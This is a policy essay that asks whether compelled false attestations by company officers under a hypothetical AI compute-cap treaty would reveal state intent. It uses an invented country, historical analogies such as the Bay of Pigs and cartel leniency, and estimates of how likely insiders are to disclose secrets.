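# Forced False Attestations as Evidence of State Intent in AI Treaties

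## Personal attestations under an AI treaty, and the argument about forced lies

A personal attestation is a signed statement in which a named individual declares that specified facts are true. American company law has used them since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts. An international treaty on artificial intelligence could similarly require named officers at AI developers to attest every few months that their company was keeping within the treaty's limits.

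The weakness of personal attestations is that a government that has ordered a violation can also order the officer to sign, and then protect the officer from any penalty for lying. There is an argument that the forced lie is still useful, because a state that compels it has to involve another person, leave more traces and commit itself to the falsehood. Nobody appears to have published the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction. Cited authors are credited only with the steps they state themselves.

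### What a treaty would limit, and who would check

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters through an enormous number of calculations. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps computers carry out. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so most treaty proposals start by capping the size of training runs.

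*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to cover training runs like that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already public when the paper was written and took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's figures. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because they let developers get more out of the same computation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a simpler agreement that caps only computation, with the parties raising the cap in steps as agreed conditions are met.

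The verifier is whoever checks compliance, whether a treaty body or a rival state. Scher and colleagues assign this work to a Coalition Technical Body under an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the computing facility and approve each run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it began.

Much of the checking consists of counting chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised processors, and only a few firms can make them. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) must be in a facility the state has declared. Each state submits a register of these clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. The register is a declaration, a statement of facts that the state makes on its own behalf, without any individual vouching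 for it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job in two: confirm that the declared computing did what its owner claims, and confirm that there is no undeclared computing. They describe six ways of doing this:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network links between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
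- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The technical methods still need a lot of research before a verifier could rely on them against a determined state, but the methods that depend on people could start with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They treat a well-resourced government as the likely cheater, and they think physical access for inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

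Personal attestations matter most where the hardware is hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. It also cites a public survey by the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey targeted only large sites, so a full search would find more, but a country could still hide a good deal of hardware.

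### What a signature adds

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five would protect whistleblowers, and four would use interviews or other human sources. Their tables have no category for a signed statement by a named officer.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes "multi-party compliance attestations" among 28 possible mechanisms. A company likely to be capable of forbidden research would periodically submit statements from several independent employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no such research was under way or planned. The model is Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires quarterly certifications and sets criminal penalties for false ones.

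The parties agree in advance on the question each attestation must answer, its date and who must sign it. The signer therefore cannot later claim that nobody asked, and the verifier will notice if a signature is missing. The other methods do not offer this. A chip count shows what hardware exists, and an inspection shows what one site looked like on one day. An interview covers only the questions the interviewer thought to ask, so an employee who kept quiet can say that nobody raised the matter.

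Scher rates personal attestations as cheap to set up but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The paper's list of adversaries begins with secret state projects, so on Scher's account attestations are weakest in the case that most worries treaty designers.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force requires personal attestations from AI developers or caps training runs. Scher and colleagues said the political will for their draft did not yet exist.

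Published draft treaty language would protect employees, contractors and public officials who report concealed chips, prohibited training or falsified declarations. It would also void any confidentiality agreement that prevented such reports and oblige the parties to offer these people asylum. These protections help a person who decides to expose a lie, but they do not require any particular person to attest by name that a declaration is true.

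American state law comes closer on paper. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large AI developer up to $1 million per violation, and that a prohibited false statement counts as a violation. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of AI, normally every quarter. But the fine falls on the company, not on an officer who signed. New York's RAISE Act, which is broadly similar, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one in which companies disclose and public bodies check what they disclose, and notes that Illinois has followed it too. Under all of these laws a state government supervises companies, and none is designed for a foreign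 verifier.

The newest commitments are voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball calls the framework self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Auditors are also outsiders who report what the company let them see, whereas an attestation is supposed to be valuable because the signer has inside knowledge.

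### Why the threat of punishment fails

Sarbanes-Oxley can deter a chief executive from lying because the prosecutor doesn't work for the executive. In a simplified model, an officer under pressure to sign a false statement weighs the expected penalty for signing, pF, against the loss from refusing, R. Here F is the penalty, p is the probability of incurring it, and R might be a lost promotion or job. The rule deters the lie when pF is larger than R.

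If only the company wants the lie, the government can change every term. It can raise p by investigating more often, raise F by writing harsher penalties, and lower R by protecting employees who refuse.

Suppose the government wants an officer to lie. Its prosecutors will not bring a case, so p, the probability of punishment for lying, falls almost to zero. R, the penalty for refusing, rises because the officer would be defying a ministry, which in some countries can lead to prison. Raising F, the legal penalty for lying, makes little difference because it is multiplied by p. A foreign court might still threaten an officer who travels, but the state can stop the officer from leaving the country.

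Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare that joining a covert AI project is a serious offence, even if a superior orders it. That might make some people more willing to refuse, but it leaves enforcement with the same government that gave the order.

A defense of using attestations against states therefore needs a purpose for them other than scaring the signer, and Finke's assumptions suggest one. Finke supposes that no outside party can switch off a great power's computers and that material penalties will be minor, so such a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation. How much a violation damages that reputation will depend partly on whether other states can show that the government planned the breach and lied about it, or only that one of its companies went rogue.

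Settling such questions is usually called "attribution," a word with two senses. In law it means treating conduct as the act of a state, and in ordinary use, establishing who was behind something. The argument about forced lies involves both senses, but its first steps need only the ordinary one.

### An invented case

Marland, an imaginary country, has joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It has one leading AI developer, Tern. The treaty requires Tern's compliance officer, Dahl, to sign a statement at the end of each quarter: *to my knowledge, Tern has carried out no training run above the cap during this quarter, and plans none.* Marland's government separately submits its chip register to the verifier.

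In January a ministry decides it wants a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the legal limit, before anyone else has one. It asks Tern's engineers to train it in an unregistered building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, Tern could finish the run within three months on roughly 640 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that satellites can reliably detect.

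Dahl has heard about the project. The signature is due on 31 March. An official visits and tells Dahl to sign as usual. The official promises that there will be no consequences, and Dahl signs.

This is a state-directed violation because the government ordered the run. If Tern had broken the cap alone and the ministry had only hidden it afterwards, it would be a cover-up. Dahl's statement is a compelled false attestation because Dahl knows it is false and signs it on the state's orders.

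Some years later the verifier learns that the run took place. The government of Marland replies that Tern acted alone and deceived everyone, including the ministry. Because of the attestation rule, investigators can test this claim by asking how Dahl came to sign, as well as by examining whatever evidence the run left behind.

### The argument, step by step

1. A state that orders a violation must either obtain a false signature or let the signature lapse.
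2. To obtain the false signature, the state must order an informed person to lie.
3. Giving that order adds people who know of the violation and of the lie.
4. Giving that order leaves records.
5. Giving that order makes the falsehood the state's own deliberate act.
6. Therefore, investigators who later uncover the violation can prove more about the state's part in it than they could have proved without the attestation rule.

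The first premise holds only if a missing signature has consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists failure to submit scheduled attestation reports among the triggers for enhanced scrutiny, alongside suspicious patterns of chip use and credible third-party reports of violations. The attestation reports need not be personally signed, but the same rule would work for a personal signature like Dahl's. If Dahl's signature did not arrive on 31 March, inspectors would start asking about Tern in April, while the run was recent or still under way.

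The second premise depends on the signer being informed. A signer whose superiors have hidden the facts can make a false attestation honestly, and a ministry may well prefer to keep its signers uninformed.

The third premise is about the circle of knowledge, meaning the people who know both that a violation exists and that someone is denying it. An engineer in the unregistered building knows about the run but may not know what Tern has told the verifier. Dahl and the official who visited know both. Baker and colleagues make the general point, though they do not apply it to forced signatures. They write that methods that depend on people rely on how hard it is for a large group to collude without leaks, and that the strength of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

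On the fourth premise, the official's visit might leave records such as a diary entry, a message arranging the meeting, a draft of the statement with the ministry's corrections, or a letter promising Dahl immunity. The training run also leaves records, such as electricity bills and code, but these show only that somebody trained a model. A record of the order to Dahl would show that a ministry knew the model was illegal and wanted the verifier to believe otherwise.

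Scher comes close to the fifth premise when discussing a different mechanism, the advance registration of research plans. Scher observes that once companies must register, a violation can only mean that the authorities misclassified the plan or that the company went around the process, which is itself a flagrant breach. This rules out innocent confusion and removes much of the room for plausible deniability. The fifth premise extends this reasoning from companies to governments. Before 31 March, Marland could have said that it failed to supervise Tern, but it loses that defence after the official's visit if investigators can prove the visit took place.

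The conclusion is only that investigators who find the run will have more evidence with the rule than without it. They may still fail to find the run, or find it and be unable to prove everything.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 each describe an effect of the order to lie, and each can hold without the other two. Dahl might keep silent for life while the ministry's letter turns up in an archive, or Dahl might defect even though the ministry wrote nothing down. But all three depend on premise 2, because if Marland can get a false signature without ordering anyone who knows the truth to lie, there is no order for investigators to find.

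## How a state can obtain a false attestation

Marland's ministry sent an official to tell Dahl to sign, but it could have gotten the form signed by 31 March in other ways, some without ordering anyone to lie.

### What counts as a compelled false attestation

A compelled false attestation meets four conditions:

1. The statement is false.
2. The signer knows that it is false.
3. The state ordered the signer to make it.
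4. Refusing would have cost the signer something real, such as a career or their freedom.

Dahl's signature meets all four conditions, assuming that Marland punishes people who defy a ministry. Events that each lack one condition look similar on paper, but investigators can learn different things from them.

If the statement is true, the state has only ordered Dahl to sign something accurate. Its lawyers may have found a reading of the words that makes the statement true.

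If Dahl doesn't know the statement is false, there are two possibilities. Tern's engineers may have miscounted the operations in a run, in which case Dahl has made an honest mistake. Or somebody may have hidden the run from Dahl, which makes the signature an uninformed attestation. Dahl's conduct is the same either way, so investigators have to look at what other people did.

If the state gave no order, the company may be responsible for the false attestation. For example, Tern's chief executive could want the model and threaten to fire Dahl without the ministry knowing.

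If refusal carried no penalty, Dahl lied voluntarily, perhaps because Dahl believes Marland needs the model. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a compelled lie, because the ministry still told an informed person to sign something false. That leaves a witness and possibly a message giving the order. But a willing liar has less reason to talk later, and if Dahl guessed what the ministry wanted and signed before anyone asked, investigators have no order to find.

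### Ordering the informed officer to sign

Marland took this course by sending an official to visit Dahl. Dahl learned from the visit that the ministry was behind the run, and whoever sent the official also knows the attestation is false. The visit may have left records, but the verifier sees only an ordinary signature that arrived on time.

Some legal systems might hinder such an order. American lawyers have debated a similar problem with warrant canaries, which are regular public statements by internet companies that they have received no secret government demand for data. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* concludes that the constitutional protection of free speech could sometimes limit the government's power to force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote *What is a warrant canary?*,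 it knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech, but it also knew of none that had upheld a canary. An American officer in Dahl's position would therefore have an argument for refusing, but it might not succeed. Dahl probably has no such argument in Marland.

### Letting the deadline pass

The ministry could tell Tern to send nothing. Nobody has to lie, and nobody else learns about the run, but the verifier sees at once that the signature is missing.

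Warrant canaries depend on the same effect. A company that removes its canary tells the public that it has received a demand, as a post on Just Security explains. A treaty can make this inference official. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach and also presume that it indicates a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

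Marland would presumably offer excuses, such as that Dahl is ill or that the form is with the lawyers. One late signature proves little, and a state that needs only three months for its training run may need excuses for only one quarter. Failing to submit the attestation therefore hurts Marland if the treaty automatically requires inspections after a short delay, but hurts it much less if the verifier must first persuade other governments that the delay is suspicious.

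### Putting a compliant person in the post

In January the ministry could move Dahl to another job and appoint one of its own former lawyers. If it tells the new officer about the run, one more person will know, though one it has reason to trust. The move would also leave Dahl wondering about the timing. The personnel records would show who arranged the change, and the verifier would see a new name on the form.

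Baker and colleagues discuss a related trick, in which a company sends impostors or the wrong employees to meet inspectors. They suggest checking each person's publications and social media, and testing whether the person has the knowledge the job requires. That test would expose a lawyer who cannot describe Tern's computing clusters, but not a competent loyalist. The verifier could also interview Dahl, who recently left the post and may know the reason for the change.

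All of this works only if there is a change to notice, but Marland could appoint a loyalist to the post on the day the treaty takes effect, years before it plans any violation.

### Narrowing the wording

A state that orders a violation may be able to obtain a true signature, contrary to Premise 1, under which it must either obtain a false one or go without.

Dahl's statement is that *Tern* has carried out no *training run above the cap*. Suppose the ministry hires Tern's engineers for three months, so that the ministry carries out the run instead of Tern. Or suppose the engineers divide the work into six runs of about 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP, each starting from the model the previous run produced. The runs total 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but each stays below the cap of 10^24. In either case, Dahl could sign and be right on a literal reading. The people who learn about the violation are the lawyers who devise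 that reading, and their advice is the trace left behind. The verifier sees a normal signature unless Marland has to ask for a change to the text.

American officials worked on evasive wording before the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, when Cuban exiles organised by the CIA tried to overthrow Fidel Castro. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962* contains the planning papers. On 12 April President Kennedy told reporters that the United States armed forces would not intervene in Cuba under any conditions. That promise did not cover the CIA, whose staff were planning and directing the invasion. A day earlier Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA officer, had suggested answering questions about American support by saying that there had been many allegations, "all of which have been denied and none of which have been proved."

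Barnes also warned that this approach had limits, because the press would treat anything short of a direct denial as an admission. A verifier is in a stronger position than those reporters, because the treaty can fix the exact sentence and the signer cannot substitute a vaguer one. The drafters would still have to word the sentence so that it counts linked runs together and covers staff on loan to the government, because premise 1 is false if the statement is loosely worded.

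### Keeping the officer ignorant

Suppose that Dahl never heard about the project. The ministry tells the engineers not to discuss it with anyone outside the building, and Dahl signs in good faith. The verifier receives the signature on time, and the ministry hasn't had to tell anyone else about the project or order anyone to lie.

Dahl would also do well in an interview. Baker and colleagues hope that employees who collude to lie will struggle to do it convincingly, but an uninformed signer has no lie to conceal. Even people working on a violation can fail to recognise it, and some Soviet scientists did not know that their work broke a treaty. Because Dahl's statement begins with "to my knowledge," it is not false if Dahl is unaware of the violation.

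Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, was in much the same position during the Bay of Pigs operation. Kennedy wanted the operation to look Cuban, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on one of the planning meetings. A CIA paper of 12 April described part of the method, in which a Cuban pilot would land a B-26 bomber in Miami shortly after the first air strikes and ask for asylum. He would claim that he and two other defecting pilots had attacked the aircraft on the ground before they left.

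The strikes came on 15 April. That afternoon Cuba's foreign minister, Raúl Roa, accused the United States of aggression before a UN committee. Stevenson replied that defectors from Castro's air force had carried out the raids. ParaScope's *A Deniability Debacle* adds that he showed a photograph of one of the planes and pointed out its Cuban markings. Stevenson said the planes were Castro's "to the best of our knowledge," which is very close to the qualification in Dahl's statement.

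Stevenson seems to have believed what he said. On 16 April he sent Washington an angry telegram saying that he had prepared his answers on the assumption that defectors inside Cuba had made the attacks, and that he now saw clear indications that at least some of the planes had come from outside. The State Department's editors do record that Barnes and three others told him about the operation in general terms some days before the landing, so ParaScope goes too far in claiming that nobody had briefed him. David Phillips, the CIA's propaganda chief, later described his shock at realising that the ambassador had fallen for the hoax. His shock suggests that carelessness may explain Stevenson's ignorance just as well as a deliberate plan would.

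Stevenson believed the story he told on 15 April, so nobody had to order him to lie and historians have no such order to find. They do have the CIA paper describing the staged defection, and the complaint Stevenson made after finding out that the story he had vouched for in public was wrong. This record supports the argument about forced lies, but only a little. The cover story fell apart within about a day because the planes could not have belonged to the Cuban air force, whereas Dahl might never find out about a well-hidden training run.

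*Roa Charges U.S. Armed Invaders* (Hamilton 1961) reports that Stevenson was still denying American aggression on 17 April. By then he had good reason to doubt the story about the planes. An officer who signs attestations every quarter could end up in a similar position. If Dahl signs in March without knowing about the run and learns of it in May, the ministry will have to either get him to lie knowingly at the end of June or go without his signature. Marland therefore has to keep Dahl ignorant for as long as the attestations cover the violation.

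Even so, keeping the signer ignorant looks like Marland's best choice whenever that is possible, and this is the strongest objection to the argument. If the government hides the run from the signer, premise 2 doesn't apply, and the premises about witnesses, records and intent fail too. The attestation rule could even help Marland, because a compliance officer who sincerely believes the statement is better cover than one who signs out of fear.

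### Requiring signers to inquire

The best reply to this objection is to make the signer responsible for looking for violations. The treaty could require Dahl to search before signing and give Dahl access to Tern's computing records. Dahl would then list the records examined and any that Tern or the government had withheld.

Baker and colleagues propose the scheme closest to this idea, but they intend it to help potential whistleblowers and do not impose it on a named signer. A verifier asks employees to check what the company has declared about their work. The company loads a computer with material such as its training code and a record of how it divides computing power among projects. An employee then reads the relevant parts in a room with one representative from each side, neither of whom can see the screen. This arrangement protects the company's secrets and makes it harder to intimidate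 the employee.

Dahl would probably not find a log of the secret run at Tern, because the run took place in an unregistered building. But the engineers came from Tern, so Dahl might notice that several of them had recorded no work since January, or that somebody had copied a large amount of training code off the company's systems. Dahl might also find small trial runs on Tern's own machines that didn't belong to any obvious project.

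Once Dahl asks about these things, the ministry can explain the gap, but then Dahl is an informed signer and premise 2 applies again. It can have someone forge timesheets and computing logs, which adds an accomplice and creates false documents for investigators to find. Or it can deny access, and Dahl will record the refusal on the list. If the ministry orders Dahl to omit the refusal, Dahl must knowingly lie about the search, which is a compelled false attestation even if Dahl never learns what the ministry was hiding.

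The Bay of Pigs papers contain a small example of such a refusal. José Miró Cardona led the exile council that served as the public face of the invasion, but the CIA had decided that briefing the council's leaders in advance was too dangerous. On 13 April Cardona told two American officials that there must be a military plan he didn't know about, and asked for a way to coordinate with the planners. One of the officials, Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, reported the request to the president and wrote that he saw no reason to grant it. Cardona's request thus produced a White House memorandum recording that American officials were knowingly withholding the plan from him.

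Under an AI treaty, a refusal could also have immediate consequences. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows challenge inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. If a signer reported that the ministry had locked away three months of records, that might be enough to justify an inspection.

### Where the duty to inquire fails

Governments often have innocent reasons to withhold records. Tern may do lawful military work, and Marland may have restricted access to part of its records since the treaty began. If Dahl's list contains the same refusals every quarter, the verifier learns nothing from seeing them in March. The parties would need to agree in advance on a set of records that no state may withhold, and states with valuable secrets will try to keep that set small.

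Signers can also inspect the right site and be shown fake equipment. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over an alleged scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes the prosecutors' claim that the defendants displayed non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's own compliance team, which audited the customer that had supposedly stored the servers. Fortune (2026) reports that there were thousands of these dummies and that the defendants allegedly used them again to fool a Commerce Department audit. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. These allegations concern a private scheme, but they describe inspectors who did inquire and were still misled. The alleged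 deception also left video evidence, although a government running a similar scheme would have more control over the cameras.

The duty is weakest when the secret run has no connection to the signer's company. Marland's ministry could use a site that Dahl has never heard of, with its own chips and engineers who have never worked for Tern. Dahl could read every record at Tern and sign a true statement, because Tern did nothing wrong. The government's declaration of its chips would be the false one.

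Baker and colleagues' list of people likely to know about an undeclared computing site includes the AI engineers, the officials who ordered the work, builders and maintenance staff, equipment suppliers, and those who handled the money and contracts. A compliance officer at an unconnected company is not on the list. The treaty could require signatures from officials responsible for the chip register, but the government could keep them ignorant too. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might keep the work compartmentalised enough, and its accomplices loyal enough, that all of them would lie.

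States have hidden much larger projects. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a doctoral dissertation published by the research institute RAND, reports that South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had secretly built and dismantled several nuclear devices. The dissertation attributes that secrecy to a coordinated deception that lasted years and involved thousands of people. An officer at a firm outside the programme who had a duty to inquire would have had nothing to find.

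How often a state could use a separate site for AI depends largely on who can train a frontier model. Marland has one leading developer, so its ministry probably needs people from Tern, and Dahl could notice their absence. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed for AI development, and a ministry that needed only a handful of engineers might not have to borrow any from Tern.

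Premise 2 is therefore reasonable when the violation relies on the signer's own company and the signer is both allowed and required to check, but it fails when the state can do the work elsewhere. The table lists Marland's choices and divides the choice to keep Dahl ignorant by what the treaty requires and where the run takes place.

| Marland's choice | Who learns of the violation or the lie | Likely trace | What the verifier sees |
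|---|---|---|---|
| Order Dahl to sign | Dahl, the messenger and the messenger's superiors | Messages, drafts, a promise of immunity | A normal signature |
| Let the deadline pass | Nobody new | The gap and any excuses | A missing signature |
| Appoint a loyalist | The new officer, if told; Dahl may suspect | Personnel records, perhaps a request to sign | A new name |
| Narrow the wording | The lawyers who devise the reading | Legal advice | A normal signature or a request to change the text |
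| Keep Dahl ignorant, with no duty to inquire | Nobody new | Instructions to hide the run | A normal, sincere signature |
| Keep Dahl ignorant despite a duty to inquire | Any forgers; Dahl may suspect | Forged records or refused requests | A listed refusal, or a normal signature if the forgery or a lie about access works |
| Use a site unconnected to Tern | Nobody at Tern | Records at the site and the ministry | A normal signature that is true of Tern |

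## Whether a forced lie adds witnesses who will talk

After the official's visit, Dahl knows both that Tern broke the cap and that Marland is denying it. Premise 3 is that an order to lie increases the number of people who know these things. However many people the order adds, they help investigators only if some of them are willing to talk.

### How much a few extra people change the odds

Suppose that each person in the circle has the same chance, p, of disclosing the secret in a given year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One person stays quiet for one year with probability 1 − p. For N people to stay quiet for t years, this has to happen N × t times, so the chance of at least one disclosure is

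1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

Suppose 20 people would know about the run and the denial without the attestation rule, and the rule adds 15. If p is 1%, the chance that somebody talks within three years rises from about 45% to 65%. If p is 0.0004%, it rises from 0.02% to 0.04%, so Marland can ignore the extra people.

The 1% example is close to the best case for the rule. For groups of these sizes, the gain peaks at about 20 percentage points, when p is about 1.2%. The gain is smaller when p is very small, because hardly anyone talks, and when p is large, because one of the original 20 would probably have talked anyway. At 5% a year, the chance of a disclosure is already 95% without the extra 15 people.

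Fifteen is also a lot of people to add with one signature. Dahl, the official and the official's superior are only three, and they would raise the chance of a disclosure from 45% to 50%. Scher's version, with statements from five or more employees, would add more people. Changing the signers every year would too, if each statement had to cover the whole period since the treaty began. Dahl's covers a single quarter, so a successor could sign it truthfully once the run was over. If five new people who knew the truth signed the longer statement each year, 15 people would have lied by the third year. The chance of a disclosure would then be about 60% rather than 65%, because the later signers would have less time to talk.

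### Looking for a realistic value of p

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate p. Grimes wanted to show that claims such as a faked Moon landing would require too many people to keep quiet. For three real secrets that came out, he estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted. He then solved for p by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out.

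- Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. Grimes counts 30,000 people over six years, which makes p about 0.0004%.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counts 6,700 people over 25 years and gets almost the same p.
- Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI scientist, exposed unsound forensic work at the bureau's laboratory. Grimes counts 500 people over six years, so p is about 0.0245%, some 60 times higher.

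Grimes's formula closely matches the one above when p is small, but when p is 1% it gives 42% and 59% instead of 45% and 65%.

The headcounts are the weakest part of the estimate. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire workforce, and Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes chose high numbers on purpose. A larger headcount implies that each person was more discreet, and he wanted to show that the Moon-landing hoax story fails even if people are very discreet. That suits his purpose, but it makes his lowest p a lower bound and a poor estimate of the true value.

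The estimate of p is much higher if fewer people knew. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same method gives a p of 0.04%, and p reaches 1% only if about a dozen knew. In the FBI case, Grimes notes that 28 people did the discredited hair analysis, and using 28 instead of 500 raises p to about 0.44%. The table shows what each value would mean for Marland over three years.

| Yearly chance that one person talks | Where the value comes from | Chance of a disclosure, 20 people | Chance of a disclosure, 35 people |
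|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% | Grimes's lowest estimate | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 0.0245% | Grimes's highest estimate | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.44% | The FBI case with 28 people | 23% | 37% |
| 1% | Illustration | 45% | 65% |
| 5% | Illustration | 95% | 99.5% |

On the other hand, Grimes used only secrets that came out, so the true p is lower than these cases suggest if many others have held. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out. Grimes concedes that this could bias his figures but thinks his generous headcounts more than make up for it. Robbins adds that the data include no groups of 10 or 20 people, roughly the size that matters in Marland.

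The paper also contained a mathematical error. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that some of Grimes's curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes had applied a formula for a fixed number of conspirators to groups that shrink as members die. He fixed this in *Correction* (2016), and the results for groups of constant size did not change. In the same comment thread, another reader objected that three cases could not establish a general value of p, and the paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) reused his lowest estimate of p.

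The criticism that most damages the argument about forced lies comes from the philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites. None of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Snowden discovered the surveillance, Whitehurst reported fraud he had taken no part in, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since all three at least worked inside the institutions concerned. But their cases only help estimate how often bystanders talk, and Dahl, who has signed a lie, might behave quite differently.

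Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, raised similar concerns. Little changed until Snowden produced documents. A treaty verifier should take such reports more seriously than the American public did, because its job is to follow them up, but it would still want more evidence than Dahl's word.

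### Signers who already knew

The formula counts people, so a signer who was already in the circle adds nothing to N. Dahl may well have been in it, having heard about the project before the official came. Dahl could have told the verifier about the run in February. After the visit, Dahl can also report the order to lie, but the verifier doesn't gain another person who can reveal the run. The official probably knew about the run too, in which case the rule has added no potential informants.

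The forced lie may even have removed a witness. In February, Dahl, much like Whitehurst, was an employee who knew about wrongdoing and had no part in it. By April, Dahl had signed a false statement and had something to hide. Suppose five of the original 20 insiders have to sign, and signing frightens all five into permanent silence. If p is 1% for everyone else, the rule lowers the chance of a disclosure within three years from 45% to 36%.

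Premise 3 therefore depends on signers who would not otherwise have known. But those are the people Marland can most easily keep ignorant, and an ignorant signer has nothing to disclose. The premise is strongest in a fairly narrow case, where the signer knows nothing at first, finds out because the treaty requires a search of Tern's records, and is then ordered to sign anyway.

### Shared guilt as a bond

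The main objection to premise 3 is that signing may silence people. Criminals have long used shared guilt to hold groups together. *Codes of the Underworld* (Gambetta 2009) describes how people who cannot rely on courts or contracts make their promises credible by giving each other compromising information. Each can then ruin the others, so none has much reason to talk.

Governments can do something similar to their own officials. *Blackmail as a Tool of State Domination* (Darden, 2001) draws on secret recordings from President Leonid Kuchma's office to describe how the Ukrainian state tolerated corruption among its officials, kept files on what they had done and threatened to prosecute those who disobeyed. An official with a clean record would have been harder to control.

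An attestation rule gives Marland material of this kind. Dahl's false statement is signed and dated, and Marland needed no surveillance to get it. The ministry promised that there would be no consequences, but it can withdraw that promise whenever Dahl becomes troublesome. If Dahl confesses, the ministry can say that Dahl deceived the government and produce the signature as proof.

The bond may be weaker than this suggests, for two reasons. First, Gambetta's criminals mostly give up their secrets voluntarily, in exchange for a partner or a place in a group, whereas Dahl gets only permission to carry on as before and may resent having to sign. Second, the threat depends on Marland's ability to carry it out, so it weakens if Dahl gets abroad or the government falls. Even Darden's evidence came from a failure of this sort of control, because the man who said he had made the recordings was one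 of Kuchma's bodyguards.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities face the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Every member is guilty, so every member has a reason to keep quiet. Leniency programmes are meant to give members a reason to talk by sparing the first to confess and punishing the others in full. Even a company that trusts its partners may confess, because it fears that one of them will confess first.

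The evidence that leniency works is fairly good, though not uniform. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, compared American cartel cases from before and after the United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. He estimated that leniency raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and cut the formation rate by 59%. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that the European Union's 1996 programme helped investigators get information and finish cases faster, but found no clear sign that it made cartels less stable. Both studies share Grimes's difficulty that nobody can observe the cartels that remain hidden. Miller had to infer their number from how discoveries rose and fell after the change.

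If a treaty could create the same race to come forward, the disclosure model would understate the effect of extra witnesses. The model treats each person's decision as independent, but under leniency each new member makes the others more nervous. Adding 15 people would then also raise the probability that each of the original 20 discloses.

Cartel members race to confess because they fear the authority that offers leniency. Dahl and the other insiders mainly fear Marland, which ordered the lie and won't punish them for keeping quiet. A foreign verifier can't create much of a race by offering immunity from penalties that nobody expects. It would have to offer something insiders want, such as asylum, money or a career abroad, and perhaps give more to whoever comes first. Insiders would start to fear punishment if they thought the government might fall, because a new government could prosecute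 them. The verifier might then get several confessions at once, but possibly years after the run.

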